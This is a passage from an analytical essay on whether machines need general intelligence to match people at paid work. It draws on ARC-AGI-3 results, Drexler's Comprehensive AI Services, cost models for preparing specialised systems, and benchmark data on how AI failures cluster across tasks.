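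By September, GPT-6 Astra could reduce an unfamiliar game to a compact set of logical rules. It invented its own shorthand for positions and plans, which ARC Prize found more precise than other models' notes. With OpenAI's memory features, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to need fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after the launch, so the finer comparisons may be unreliable.

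People were still much cheaper than Astra. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or $139 a game even if it covered all 135 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. Astra played these games better than most people, but it had not matched them by the standard of what a buyer would choose.

### One model, two scores

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface, and the model keeps only the notes it chose to carry forward between moves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations rather than losing them.

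Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort suggest that memory was the main obstacle. ARC Prize tested six levels, from none to maximum. On the Standard harness, the scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent, and Astra did better with no extra reasoning (35.2 percent) than with a little (17.5 percent). With the adapter, which let Astra keep its earlier work, all six scores were between 96.7 and 99.9 percent, so extra reasoning made little difference.

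Constantin's title goes too far in attributing the high score to the harness instead of the model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 percent with the same kind of help, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored about 60 points more. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI measured the lower figure itself, but the model must account for much of such a large difference. The memory features give a model no information about the games, and a weaker model with a good memory still fails most of them.

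For the same reason, the adapter differs from the handmade harness in the Duke experiment. Chollet considers a harness unfair if its makers designed it for the benchmark or built in knowledge of the format. He accepts general settings that any customer can use, if the company reports the settings and the cost. This standard suits the argument about paid work well, because a firm that uses a machine gets the model and its memory together. If the same memory helps with games, tax returns and letters to suppliers, it isn't preparation for a particular task.

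The Standard harness is better for ranking models from different companies, since the providers' features differ. The adapter is fairer for comparing machines with people, because people remember the last move too. The gap between the two results still shows that the model was bad at deciding what to write down. That matters to a firm that plans to run an agent for weeks, when even a provider's memory features may have to discard some of what the agent learned.

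ARC Prize also let Astra write and run its own code. In a maze with guards and patrols, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat, predict how the patrols would move, and check its predictions against what happened. In effect, Astra did the task-specific preparation that engineers do under premise 3. If models can do this reliably in ordinary workplaces, preparation could become much cheaper, and it will matter less to a buyer whether a machine is general or a collection of special tools.

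### How unfamiliar are the games?

Each ARC-AGI-3 game is new to the player, but all of them are played in turns on a board, with fixed rules and a definite way to win. A developer could prepare a system for this kind of game, and it might then cope with a new one while remaining useless at anything else.

This has already happened with the first version of the test, ARC-AGI-1, in which the player must work out each coloured-grid puzzle's hidden rule from a few examples. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, which is tiny by current standards. The company's researchers trained it from scratch on ARC data in about four hours. It solved about 76 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, but only about 17 percent of the harder puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format. Nobody would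 call this model generally intelligent, but it solved most of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, whose rules it had to infer on the spot.

The public contest for ARC-AGI-3 raises the same doubt. ARC Prize (2026) describes the leading entry at the end of June, from the team Tufa Labs. The entry converts the board into Python variables, and a small open-source language model plays by writing and running code. Tufa Labs won the contest in December with 72.56 percent, according to Faisal. That is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the Standard harness, although the two results come from different conditions. A small model can evidently score well on these games if people who know the format have built software around it.

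So a high score on ARC-AGI-3 can come from general ability or from preparation for the format. The leading companies' models probably scored well mostly because of general ability. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize credited Claude Opus 5's jump in July to stronger logical reasoning, which let the model explore and plan more independently. These models also write software, fill in forms and answer legal questions, which Cognizant's model can't do. But the companies have not shown how much they practised on similar games, so practice may explain some of the rise between March and September.

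ARC Prize says that Astra made meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that it is AGI. The ARC-AGI-3 games have predictable mechanics and definite goals, and ARC Prize points out that they lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. In a job, the goal may be unclear even to the person who set it, as with the manager who wanted "the usual people" at her meeting. A worker may also have to judge whether a goal is worth pursuing, which the games don't require.

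### Simple questions and small changes

A machine that can solve unfamiliar games may still make mistakes that no child would make. Google DeepMind published a test of such mistakes, Humanity's First Exam, on 24 November 2026. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes 544 elementary questions, in text and pictures, covering 20 basic capabilities. One example shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The exam aims to test whether a model answers such questions correctly every time, even when they are changed slightly.

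Consistency is a hard standard to meet. If a model has a 95 percent chance of getting each of ten versions of a question right, and its mistakes are independent, it has only about a 60 percent chance of getting all ten right.

A model could fail this test for two reasons. If it reads the sign correctly today and incorrectly tomorrow, it is unreliable. If it always succeeds with the third letter and always fails with the fourth, its skill doesn't extend even to a very similar case. Only the second kind of failure is direct evidence against general intelligence, although a buyer may care just as much about the first.

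Google says leading models have made significant progress on the exam over the past six months. LSDI notes in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) that Google's announcement gave no scores for individual models, and warns that success on the exam would not be a full assessment of an AI system's reliability. Google is also inviting people to submit everyday questions that current models get wrong. This will keep the exam difficult, but selecting questions that models fail will make it a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary use.

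### Learning on the job

New employees are often of little use in their first week, but firms hire them because they expect them to learn who the clients are, which forms matter and what went wrong last time. This ability to learn on the job may be the most important part of general intelligence for the argument about paid work, and it is also the part with the least evidence.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 an overall score of 27 percent and GPT-5 57 percent. Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. The paper also warns that holding a very large amount of text in working memory can hide this weakness. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so its score is out of date as an estimate of what the best models can do now. The warning still applies, because a model that rereads its notes before each task may seem to have learned more than it has.

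Ordinary language models don't change their internal parameters while a customer uses them. They store what they learn on the job in notes, saved conversations or small programs, as Astra did when it played ARC-AGI-3. This can work very well. A locksmith who looks up an unusual lock in his own notebook has learned from his last visit, even if he couldn't have recited what he wrote. But Polanyi's paradox applies here too, because some skills are hard to write down. An assistant may sense which complaints will turn into lawsuits without being able to put that into a note.

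ARC-AGI-3 probably provides the best evidence from 2026 on this kind of learning. Its levels get harder, and a player can't finish them efficiently without using what they learned in earlier ones. Astra's results show that a current model can learn an unfamiliar system by trial and error and then act on what it learned at least as efficiently as a person.

The main limitation of these games is that they are short. Human testers attempted about nine in a 90-minute session, or one every ten minutes. The assistant who learned whom to invite to the budget meeting needed several months, and on most days she learned nothing about it. A machine in her position would have to recognise which of thousands of events were worth remembering, and drop what it had learned when the finance director left. Success in a ten-minute game is little evidence that it could do this.

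Other evaluations don't fill the gap well. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys ways of measuring agents and treats learning and adaptation as a separate dimension, defined as the ability to improve performance and modify behaviour. It criticises evaluation work as scattered and lacking a standard collection of methods. Most tests start the model afresh on each task, so they can't show whether it would have done better after three months in the job.

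A firm could test whether an AI agent learns on the job with a fairly simple experiment. It would put the agent to work in an accounts department for three months and let it keep any notes. Then it would give the next hundred invoices both to this agent and to a fresh copy of the same model that had only the department's written manual. If the experienced agent made far fewer mistakes, it would have learned on the job. The firm could run the same comparison between an employee of three months and a new recruit. The larger the agent's improvement relative to the employee's, the less task-specific preparation the firm would have to pay for.

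### Has general AI arrived?

Some researchers think AI reached general intelligence some time ago. Goldfeder and colleagues cite a 2023 essay in which Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig claimed that AGI was already here. In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made the case in a *Nature* comment whose title describes the evidence for human-level intelligence as clear. They argue that general intelligence doesn't require perfection or mastery of every field, since no person has either.

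They are right about the standard. We don't deny that a surgeon is intelligent because she can't repair a boiler or sometimes forgets a name. If we judged machines by the same standard, a list of their odd mistakes would not be enough to show that they lack intelligence. A critic would have to show that the mistakes reveal a missing ability.

Events since then have strengthened their case. In February, someone could object that models had merely absorbed an enormous range of human knowledge. The launch scores on ARC-AGI-3 a few weeks later seemed to confirm this, because a model that could write a legal brief was almost helpless in a simple game without instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol still scored only 7.8 percent, which struck Alberto because AI had by then refuted a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Two model generations later, the objection no longer holds for short games. The same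 kind of model that drafts contracts can now explore an unfamiliar game, work out its rules and find its goal, with no engineering for that game.

The case against rests mostly on how systems perform over longer periods and outside the computer. Goldfeder and colleagues disagree with Chen and his co-authors about whether language alone is enough for intelligence. They cite the coffee test to point out that human intelligence also adapts to unfamiliar physical places. Success at ARC-AGI-3 doesn't answer this objection, because its players never have to handle physical objects. The objection is serious for an argument about all paid work, since cleaners, nurses and electricians do much of that work, but it has less force for an argument about office work alone.

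The difference between Astra's two scores is further evidence against current systems having the general intelligence the argument needs. A person who could use only her own notes would surely play worse too, but few people would struggle to write down what they had just discovered about a simple game. Together with the lack of evidence about learning over months, this makes it doubtful that the models could replace an experienced employee in a job that nobody has documented.

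On the evidence so far, current systems are quite general in short computer tasks where they can explore freely and see the results of their actions. They often adapt to new tasks of this kind without any task-specific engineering. The case for calling them general is much weaker for work that depends on months of experience or on handling objects in unfamiliar places. Even if two people agree about every test result, one who judges generality by the number of abilities a system has will be more likely to say that AGI has arrived than one who expects a machine to learn a job as a new employee does.

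A defender of the claim can accept either verdict. Under the claim, general intelligence is one way to meet a necessary condition for matching people at most paid work, so a machine could have it and still be too expensive or unreliable to match them. But if Chen and his co-authors are right, general intelligence has already arrived, and forecasters can't treat its arrival as the moment when machines take over most jobs. They would have to ask how much generality each kind of work requires and whether a specialised system could do it for less.

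## Covering the economy with many specialised systems

Firms could buy a specialised system for each kind of work instead of waiting for a general one. The fourth premise of the argument is that preparing enough of these systems to cover most of the economy would cost too much. Drexler (2019) makes the most developed case against this premise in *Reframing Superintelligence*.

### Services that build services

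Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, calls his proposal Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). A service is a bounded piece of work that an AI system does for a client, such as translating a document or planning a car's route. Large services would pass parts of their work to smaller ones, and together all these services would come to cover almost every task people do.

One of these services would develop new services. If a client wanted something no existing service could do, the development service would interpret the request, ask about anything unclear and suggest a design. It would then build and test the new service, monitor it in use and use the client's feedback to improve it.

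Drexler was writing mainly about safety. He wanted to show that very capable AI need not be a single agent with its own goals, and he did not estimate the cost of automating paid work. But his proposal suggests two ways that cost could be lower than assumed in the fourth premise.

One way to improve specialised systems is to train them centrally. A company with a fleet of self-driving cars can combine the driving data from all of them, train an improved system once and copy it to every car, whereas human drivers each have to learn separately.

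The other is to reuse earlier work. Drexler imagines tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together, and services as tiles that each cover an area. A new request goes to the nearest tile. If it falls in a gap, developers or a development service can adapt a neighbouring system. For example, a program that reads Spanish invoices would be a good starting point for one that reads Portuguese invoices. The first client has to wait and pay for data and computing, but later clients with the same need do not. So preparing systems for 1,000 tasks may cost much less than 1,000 times the cost of preparing one.

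*Myth* (2026), by the think tank RethinkX, applies a simpler version of this idea to jobs. It argues that a collection of narrow but highly capable systems, combined with a robot body, can replace human labour without general intelligence. It cites AlphaFold and chess programs as proof that narrow systems can far exceed people. These examples prove that for single tasks, but the premise is about how many such systems anyone can afford to build. RethinkX also suggests that people could operate robots remotely until the robots' own AI improves. A robot that depends on a remote operator for the difficult parts doesn't yet match a person, because the operator supplies the flexibility.

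### Training in simulated workplaces

The current version of the plan is to train AI models in simulations of one occupation's work after another. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* describes companies that build imitations of common office programs, including Gmail, the chat program Slack and the customer database Salesforce. Developers can combine these into longer exercises. A model might be halfway through writing a program when a simulated colleague asks on Slack for another feature. The model practises by reinforcement learning, so each exercise needs a way to score the result.

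Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, proposes a way to produce such exercises in bulk in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*. In "replication training", a model has to reproduce an existing piece of software. The copy should do exactly what the original does, so developers don't have to invent a goal for each exercise. Mechanize admits that good tests still take a lot of engineering and that programmers rarely have to copy software exactly. It also thinks models will need tens of thousands of years' worth of task experience.

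Offices are harder to simulate than software. A simulated accounts department can include invoices, a bank website and a colleague who answers questions, but its designers also have to anticipate informal details, such as a discount that a supplier promised over lunch. *Some thoughts on the environment problem in agent training*, a post on LessWrong, warns that an agent trained in unrealistic environments learns only how to solve those environments. Real systems have many interdependent parts that fail in different ways, while a simplified exercise may have a single broken part.

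A model trained like this for 500 occupations might still count as a specialised system, like System A, the well-practised office program that failed on a new customs form. If engineers have to build another simulation for occupation 501, at about the same cost as each of the first 500, the model has many skills but little generality.

### When preparation pays

A developer should prepare a system for a task if the saving over the system's life exceeds the cost of preparing it:

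s × W × L > P + n × F

- W is what employers pay in wages for the task each year.
- s is the share of those wages that the system saves, after the cost of running it, checking its work and fixing its mistakes.
- L is the number of years the system lasts.
- P is the cost of preparing a system for this kind of task.
- n is the number of workplaces that will use it.
- F is the cost of fitting it to each workplace.

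This example uses invented numbers to show which of these costs matter most. Suppose an economy has 20,000 kinds of task and pays $10 trillion a year in wages. Some tasks account for much more pay than others, so assume that the task of rank r accounts for about $954 billion divided by r each year. The largest task then accounts for $954 billion, the tenth largest for $95 billion and the 10,000th for $95 million. Each system saves 10 percent of its task's wages every year for five years, or half a year's wages in total.

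If preparation costs $50 million per task, it pays off for every task worth more than $100 million a year. About 9,500 tasks exceed that threshold, and they account for about 93 percent of all wages.

Suppose engineers also have to fit each system to 10,000 workplaces, because every office has its own forms, software and unwritten rules. At $50,000 per workplace this costs $500 million per task, and at $500,000 it costs $5 billion. The last two rows of the table count only this local cost, since adding the original $50 million would barely change them.

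| What engineers pay for | Cost per task | Tasks worth preparing | Share of wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system that works everywhere | $50 million | about 9,500 | 93% |
| Fitting to 10,000 workplaces at $50,000 each | $500 million | about 950 | 71% |
| Fitting to 10,000 workplaces at $500,000 each | $5 billion | about 95 | 49% |

Each tenfold increase in cost removes nine tenths of the tasks but only about 22 percentage points of the wages, because the largest tasks account for so much of them.

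On these assumptions, variation between workplaces matters more than the number of task types. If there were 200,000 kinds of task instead of 20,000, each costing $50 million to prepare for, and wages followed the same pattern, preparation would still be worth its cost for tasks that account for about 75 percent of wages. Reducing that share to 49 percent would take more than 70 million kinds of task. With only 20,000 kinds, the share would fall just as far if each system had to be fitted to 10,000 workplaces at $500,000 each.

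For a single employer, a local cost of $50,000 to fit a system is worthwhile only if the workplace spends at least $100,000 a year on the task. At $500,000, it must spend at least $1 million a year. A large insurer may spend that much on reading claims, but a dentist's surgery doesn't spend that much on any of its receptionist's tasks.

In this example, the share of wages falls below half, as the fourth premise requires, only if fitting costs more than about $450,000 per workplace. So the premise holds only if local fitting is very expensive or the other assumptions are too generous.

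If all 20,000 tasks were worth the same amount, each would be worth $500 million a year, and automating it would save $250 million over five years. Preparing a system would then be worthwhile for every task if it cost $50 million per task, and for none if it cost $500 million. If the systems saved 50 percent of wages instead of 10, the share in the last row would rise from 49 to about 64 percent. Real workplaces also differ in size, so developers could fit a system to the largest ones and leave the rest to people.

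The example also assumes that $50 million is enough to prepare a specialised system for any task. That may be plausible for reading invoices, but nobody knows how much it would cost to prepare a system for open-heart surgery.

### A study with real costs

Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, made a similar calculation for computer vision, the part of AI that interprets images, using real wages and firm sizes. They introduce it with the example of a bakery, where checking whether ingredients have gone bad takes about 6 percent of a baker's work. A bakery with five bakers, each paid $48,000, could save about $14,000 a year by automating the checks, far less than a vision system would cost.

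To find out how common such cases are, the researchers searched the O*NET database by hand. It listed 19,265 tasks at the time, and they found 420 pieces of work that a vision system might do, such as inspecting products for damage. They then asked people who knew each job how accurate a worker had to be, and estimated what it would cost to train a system to the same standard.

Engineering was a large part of the cost. Svanberg and colleagues used figures from an earlier project: $1,765,000 to build a system and $242,840 a year to maintain it. Over an assumed five-year life, with future costs discounted at 5 percent a year, that comes to about $2.9 million, excluding data and computing.

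They found that if each firm had to build its own systems, only 23 percent of the pay for vision tasks was worth automating. Even a firm as large as Walmart couldn't profitably automate 15 percent of its vision work. They also tried a "bare-bones" version, with free data, free computing and a small engineering team, that costs roughly $720,000 over five years. This raised the share only to 49 percent.

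Sharing systems among employers would make a much bigger difference. If one system could do each task for the whole American economy, the share would rise to 88 percent. The full engineering cost would be the same, but all the employers would split it.

As in the invented example, the study found that costs have to fall many times over for the share worth automating to rise steadily. It also gives some idea of a realistic local cost. The bare-bones version costs more per firm than the $500,000 per workplace in the last row of the table, although a firm may have many workplaces.

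Svanberg and colleagues doubted that firms would soon share systems on that scale. A system that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find cancer in ultrasound images, even though O*NET puts both under one task. Sellers have to persuade thousands of firms to buy, and firms may refuse to release the data needed for training. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* summarises the forecast from this work that automation would cause a good deal of disruption at first, in tasks already worth automating, and then slow until business models changed or costs fell sharply.

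The 23 percent figure is out of date because it rests on cloud prices from 2023 and a model design from 2014, and assumes that engineers must train a system for each task. In one of the study's cases, a manufacturer wanted to identify its parts from customers' photographs of broken ones. Svanberg and colleagues thought no supplier of a general model would have enough data to recognise every firm's parts. But a model that can compare a photograph with the firm's catalogue doesn't need earlier training on those parts. If current models can do this accurately enough, much of the cost of adapting a system to each firm disappears.

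### Leaving part of the task to people

Some of the same researchers have since extended the calculation to systems that do only part of a task (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*). They observe that good accuracy is often cheap while near-perfect accuracy is very expensive, so a firm may save most by automating only part of the task and leaving the rest to people.

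They use entropy, the measure of uncertainty in Ashby's law, to work out how much labour an imperfect system saves. Suppose a worker faces 6 bits of uncertainty about what an image shows and has to reduce it to 1 bit to do the job acceptably. If a machine removes 4 of the 5 bits that must go, then in the model, this saves four fifths of the worker's time. This overestimates the saving if the worker has to look at the whole image again to check the machine's answer.

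On this measure, systems replace much more of the labour in simple tasks than in complex ones. When a system only has to choose between 2 categories, a small training run replaces 80 percent of the labour, and a larger run replaces 91 percent. With 500 categories, the figures are 35 and 75 percent. Li and colleagues estimate that vision systems shared within an industry could take over about 24 percent of an airport security screener's work, since most images involve fewer than about ten categories. For zoologists, who may have to tell 260 kinds of animal apart, the estimate is about 6 percent.

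Li and colleagues find that if each firm builds its own systems, only 10.8 percent of vision tasks, measured by pay, are worth automating, and most of that automation is partial. The share rises to 96.7 percent if firms in the same industry group share systems, and to 99.6 percent if firms share them across the whole economy.

They conclude that partial automation will often be the long-run outcome, but their own numbers support this only where firms build their own systems. With one system for the whole economy, full automation is the cheapest choice for work that earns 95.8 percent of the pay. But they call that case an upper bound, and it assumes that a shared system needs no separate preparation for each workplace. So the result shows how much firms would gain if local variation were not a problem, but not whether it is a problem.

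Vision tasks are also a small part of the economy. Li and colleagues find that even if vision systems were fully shared, they would take over tasks that account for less than 4 percent of all American pay.

### Patel's argument about small local tasks

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had recently been looking at slides and deciding whether each dot was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. The researcher replied that this was a textbook problem for AI and that training a system to do it would be easy.

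Patel thinks the researcher missed the point. He argues that people are valuable because nobody has to build a training process for every small part of their job. It wouldn't be worth building one to recognise macrophages on one laboratory's slides, and then another for the next small task.

Suppose the biologist earns $80,000 a year and spends 5 percent of her time on these dots. The work then costs the laboratory $4,000 a year. A system that did all of it perfectly for five years would save $20,000, which wouldn't pay an engineer for long. She may do dozens of tasks like this, and next year some of them will be different.

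Her own training took years, but she can use it for nearly everything she does in the laboratory. Learning to recognise macrophages on a new kind of slide may therefore take her only an afternoon.

One reply is that firms will change the work. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a response to Patel's essay about AI's inability to learn on the job, Zvi Mowshowitz expects people to build around what models can do instead of giving up when the models don't fit "existing human-shaped holes". For instance, all laboratories might prepare their slides in the same way so that one system could read them. This may well happen, but it doesn't help a critic of the claim, because standardising the slides narrows the environment.

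Instead of training a system for one laboratory, a company could train it on slides from a thousand laboratories with different stains, microscopes and procedures. The system might then handle the next laboratory's slides without any adjustment. This is Drexler's central learning, and it doesn't require laboratories to standardise their methods. It works less well for tasks that only a few laboratories do, because there are fewer customers to share the cost and fewer examples to learn from.

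AI could also make custom training cheaper by doing the engineering itself. If an agent could collect the biologist's past decisions, train a small model overnight and test it, all for $200, the project would be worthwhile even if the model did only $4,000 of work a year. Patel's argument would then no longer be a reason to think the biologist's job was safe from specialised systems, but only because the agent had become very good at building them.

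### Is a builder of services generally intelligent?

A collection of specialised systems needs some way to send each task to the right one. In *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017), Bundy, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, mentions a "Big Switch" that would do this, but writes that researchers generally consider it inadequate because people routinely combine several mental processes, which a switch does not do.

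Suppose a driver sends his insurer a letter claiming that his car was parked when another car hit it, along with a photograph that shows skid marks behind his own wheels. A switch could send the letter to a system that reads text and the photograph to a system that assesses damage. Both could do their jobs perfectly without anyone noticing the contradiction. Engineers could build a third system to compare letters with photographs, but they would have to know beforehand that the comparison mattered.

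Bundy nevertheless expects automation to come from a coalition of narrow systems, with people coordinating them and handling unusual cases. That would make workers much more productive, but people would still supply the general intelligence. How much of the coordination machines can take over is a separate question.

A switch also has nowhere to send a task that none of its systems can do. In *A New Framework for Machine Intelligence*, Torres Montoya (2018) imagines two machines. The first recognises which of many environments it is in and applies the stored best solution for it. The second has no stored solutions and must invent and test its own. The first performs better as long as its list is complete, but Torres Montoya considers only the second intelligent. He suggests that the purpose of general intelligence is to find some solution to a new problem and, if necessary, to build an efficient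 narrow one.

By that standard, CAIS contains general intelligence, because it includes a service that can build whatever other service a client needs. Drexler himself equates general intelligence with an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and writes that integrated, extensible AI services would constitute general artificial intelligence. He rejects the assumption that this intelligence must belong to a single agent.

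So a complete version of CAIS would not refute the claim. Machines would still be matching people by using general intelligence, even if that intelligence were spread over thousands of programs that could each do little alone. A defender of the claim could therefore accept nearly everything Drexler proposes.

But defenders shouldn't call every automated builder general, or they will make the claim impossible to refute. To count as general, a builder too should have to learn unfamiliar work about as easily as a competent new employee. A builder passes this test if it reads the guidance on a new customs form, asks a clerk to correct 20 drafts and then produces a working system. It fails if it needs 100,000 corrected forms and three months of computing, even if no engineer has to help it.

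The second kind of builder could still be cheap, for example if the forms are already in a database and the computing costs $5,000. In the earlier example, fitting a system to 10,000 workplaces at $5,000 each costs $50 million per task, so preparation would again be worth its cost for work that accounts for about 93 percent of wages. If builders like this could prepare systems for most tasks, machines might match people across most paid work without general intelligence or simplified workplaces. This is probably the most plausible way the claim could be false.

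The main obstacle is a lack of data. Large companies have databases of 100,000 similar forms, but a biologist may have only a few hundred slides, and an assistant who knows whom to invite to the budget meeting has no written examples. To automate work like theirs, a builder needs a system that can learn from a little instruction and a few corrections. The more such work the system can handle, the closer it comes to passing the test for general intelligence.

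### Generality as a by-product

Trying to cover the economy with specialised systems might also produce a general one before the work is finished. Something similar happened with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI trained it to predict text, but it could also pick up new tasks from a few examples in its instructions, an ability nobody had designed it to have. In *Scaling hypothesis*, Gwern attributes this to the huge variety of problems in internet text, which made a general ability to learn useful for predicting it.

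Mechanize hopes that simulated workplaces will do the same for work that takes many steps. Its essay *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (2025) predicts that training across thousands of environments will produce models able to adapt quickly to entirely new tasks, so it is only partly a plan for specialised systems. A reader commenting on the essay calls this a great hypothesis to test but doubts that it is true, since even excellent tests of copied software may not help a model with a completely different kind of task.

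Both views are reasonable on the evidence so far. The rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores suggests that broad training can produce some general ability, though practice on similar games may explain part of the rise. An office also has more kinds of hidden information than a game on a small board.

Developers could test the hypothesis by leaving some occupations out of training. They might train one model on 50 simulated occupations and another on 200, then measure how much preparation each needs to do the work of a customs broker, which neither had practised. If the second model needed a tenth as much as the first, the extra occupations would have made it more general. If both needed the same amount, the extra occupations would have added skills without making the model more general.

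The result would matter more to forecasters than the number of occupations a company has simulated. If preparation gets much cheaper with each occupation, the last thousand tasks could be automated very quickly, and a general machine would be doing them. If the cost stays the same, companies will start with the tasks that employ the most people and get to the biologist's slides late or never.

### Running costs

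Specialised systems may have an advantage even after general ones exist. *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, an entry for a prize on forecasting AI, predicts that 1,000 narrow networks would outperform a single general system with the same total data and computing power. It argues that a general system has to run its whole enormous network for every question, and that its makers have to check its behaviour on far more kinds of request.

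Like Langlois, Bundy expects narrow machines to remain worth building. He borrows an analogy from the philosopher Maggie Boden. Engineers now understand how birds fly and could build ever more accurate artificial birds, but the cost would become exorbitant, and aeroplanes and helicopters already meet our needs. Bundy imagines a zoo of narrow machines, each with as much intelligence as its task requires.

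A general system doesn't have to run its whole network at once, which weakens the argument about enormous networks. In a mixture of experts, a small part of the network determines which other parts run for each input. Drexler cites work from 2017 in which this design increased a model's capacity by a factor of 100 to 1,000 with little extra computation.

Even where specialised systems are cheaper to run, someone first has to pay to build them. Suppose a general model answers a customer's query for 20 cents, and a specialised one would do it for 2 cents but costs $1 million to build. The specialised system saves money only after about 5.6 million queries. A large bank might reach that number within a year, while a small shop never would. If both running costs fell by 90%, the bank would need about 56 million queries to recover the $1 million. Cheaper computing can therefore favour general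 models, unless building specialised systems gets cheaper too.

If a person costs $10 per query, both machines are much cheaper. In such work, running costs determine which machine a buyer chooses, but not whether machines can match people. Running costs matter more for long tasks such as those in OSWorld 2.0, where an attempt by Claude Opus 4.8 cost about as much as a skilled person's time. A specialised system that did those tasks equally well at a tenth of the running cost could lead a buyer to choose a machine instead of hiring someone.

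## Exceptions, dependent tasks and opponents

A machine that does a task as well as a person for less money may still be a poor replacement for that person. Most paid tasks are steps in something larger, such as closing a company's accounts, and one bad step can spoil the rest. Somebody has to do the steps the machine can't. In some work, other people also profit from finding the machine's mistakes.

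### Chains of steps

Suppose closing the accounts takes 20 steps, and a mistake in any of them makes the result useless. If mistakes are independent, a machine that gets 99 percent of steps right finishes correctly about 82 percent of the time (0.99²⁰), and one that gets 95 percent right finishes correctly about 36 percent of the time. To finish correctly 99 percent of the time, a machine could make only about one mistake in 2,000 steps.

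Toby Ord's essay on half-lives applies the same reasoning to time. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work and completes half of all one-hour tasks, it will complete a quarter of two-hour tasks.

People make mistakes too, but they notice many of them in time. If the machine that gets 95 percent of steps right caught and fixed nine in ten of its mistakes, it would get 99.5 percent of steps right and close about 90 percent of accounts correctly. The agents in OSWorld 2.0 put little effort into catching and fixing their mistakes.

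Where the mistakes fall also matters. Suppose again that a machine gets 95 percent of steps right. If its mistakes are all in the accounts of a few clients who trade in several currencies, it closes up to 95 percent of accounts correctly. If it always fails at the same step, such as calling a supplier about a missing invoice, it closes none, although a clerk could make the call in five minutes. In both cases the firm can give the difficult part to a person, but if the mistakes fall at random, somebody has to check everything.

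### Failures cluster on particular tasks

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on which pattern is more common. The researchers wrote 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant or checking a bill, based on more than 10 million requests people had made to AI assistants. Each task comes with realistic files, some of them outdated or contradictory. The researchers ran 12 models in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each combination. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion for correctness and safety.

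GPT-6 Astra had the highest average, passing 62.5 percent of single attempts. The last column of the table shows the results expected if every attempt had the same, independent chance of passing.

| Three attempts at the same task | GPT-6 Astra (%) | Equal, independent chances (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All three pass | 48.8 | 24.4 |
| Some pass and some fail | 26.3 | 70.3 |
| All three fail | 24.9 | 5.3 |

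Astra's failures therefore cluster in particular tasks. It either passed every time or failed every time on about three quarters of them, so an employer could learn which tasks to give it and which to give to people. But the employer would have to check many results first. Three passes in a row are weak evidence that Astra is reliable at a task, since a machine with an 80 percent chance of passing would pass three times in a row about half the time.

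Strict grading probably explains some of the clustering. In one task, the assistant had to pick a restaurant that every guest could reach, afford and eat at, and name the files that supported its choice. Across all models, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right restaurant, but only 152 passed, and 331 failed only because they didn't name the required files. This omission wouldn't matter to the guests, though it might matter to an auditor. The harness also made a difference. With GPT-6.1 Sol, eight of nine attempts in the Codex harness failed for this reason alone, compared with one of nine in OpenClaw. So some repeated failures may be easy to fix.

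Other repeated failures would worry buyers. In a task about freight bills, 214 of 531 attempts recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. Among attempts that met every correctness criterion, 9.9 percent still broke a safety requirement, such as keeping private information out of a reply.

The grader was an AI model, which agreed with human graders on 89.9 percent of individual criteria. When Koc and colleagues had it grade 40 submissions repeatedly, it passed six on some attempts and failed them on others. Inconsistent grading like this makes failures look more random than they are, while errors that the grader repeats every time make them look less random. The tasks are personal errands, so failures may be more or less clustered in paid work.

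### Handing work back and forth

Even when a firm knows which steps a machine can do, it may not benefit from using the machine. A machine might do five steps of a ten-step job well. If they are the first five, a person can check the result once and carry on. If they are every other step, she has to explain the work and check the result five times, which may take longer than doing those steps herself.

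*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models this problem. In the model, people do some steps by hand and some with AI's help, while AI does others alone in unbroken runs called chains. Firms bundle the steps into jobs, weighing the gains from specialisation against the cost of coordination. The usual rule that each step should go to whoever is relatively better at it can fail, because a firm might let AI do a step that a person does better to avoid breaking the chain.

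Demirer and colleagues find support for this in data on AI use. The steps that AI carries out tend to be adjacent, and people use AI less in jobs where the suitable steps are scattered. So two jobs with the same share of suitable steps can differ a lot in how much of the work AI takes over.

### When one bad task spoils the job

Few people would pay a cook who gets most of a recipe right. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, argues that most real work is like this, and traces the idea to a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer. Kremer named his model after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Its central formula is

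Y = B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

- Y is the value of the output.
- B is what the output would be worth if every task went perfectly.
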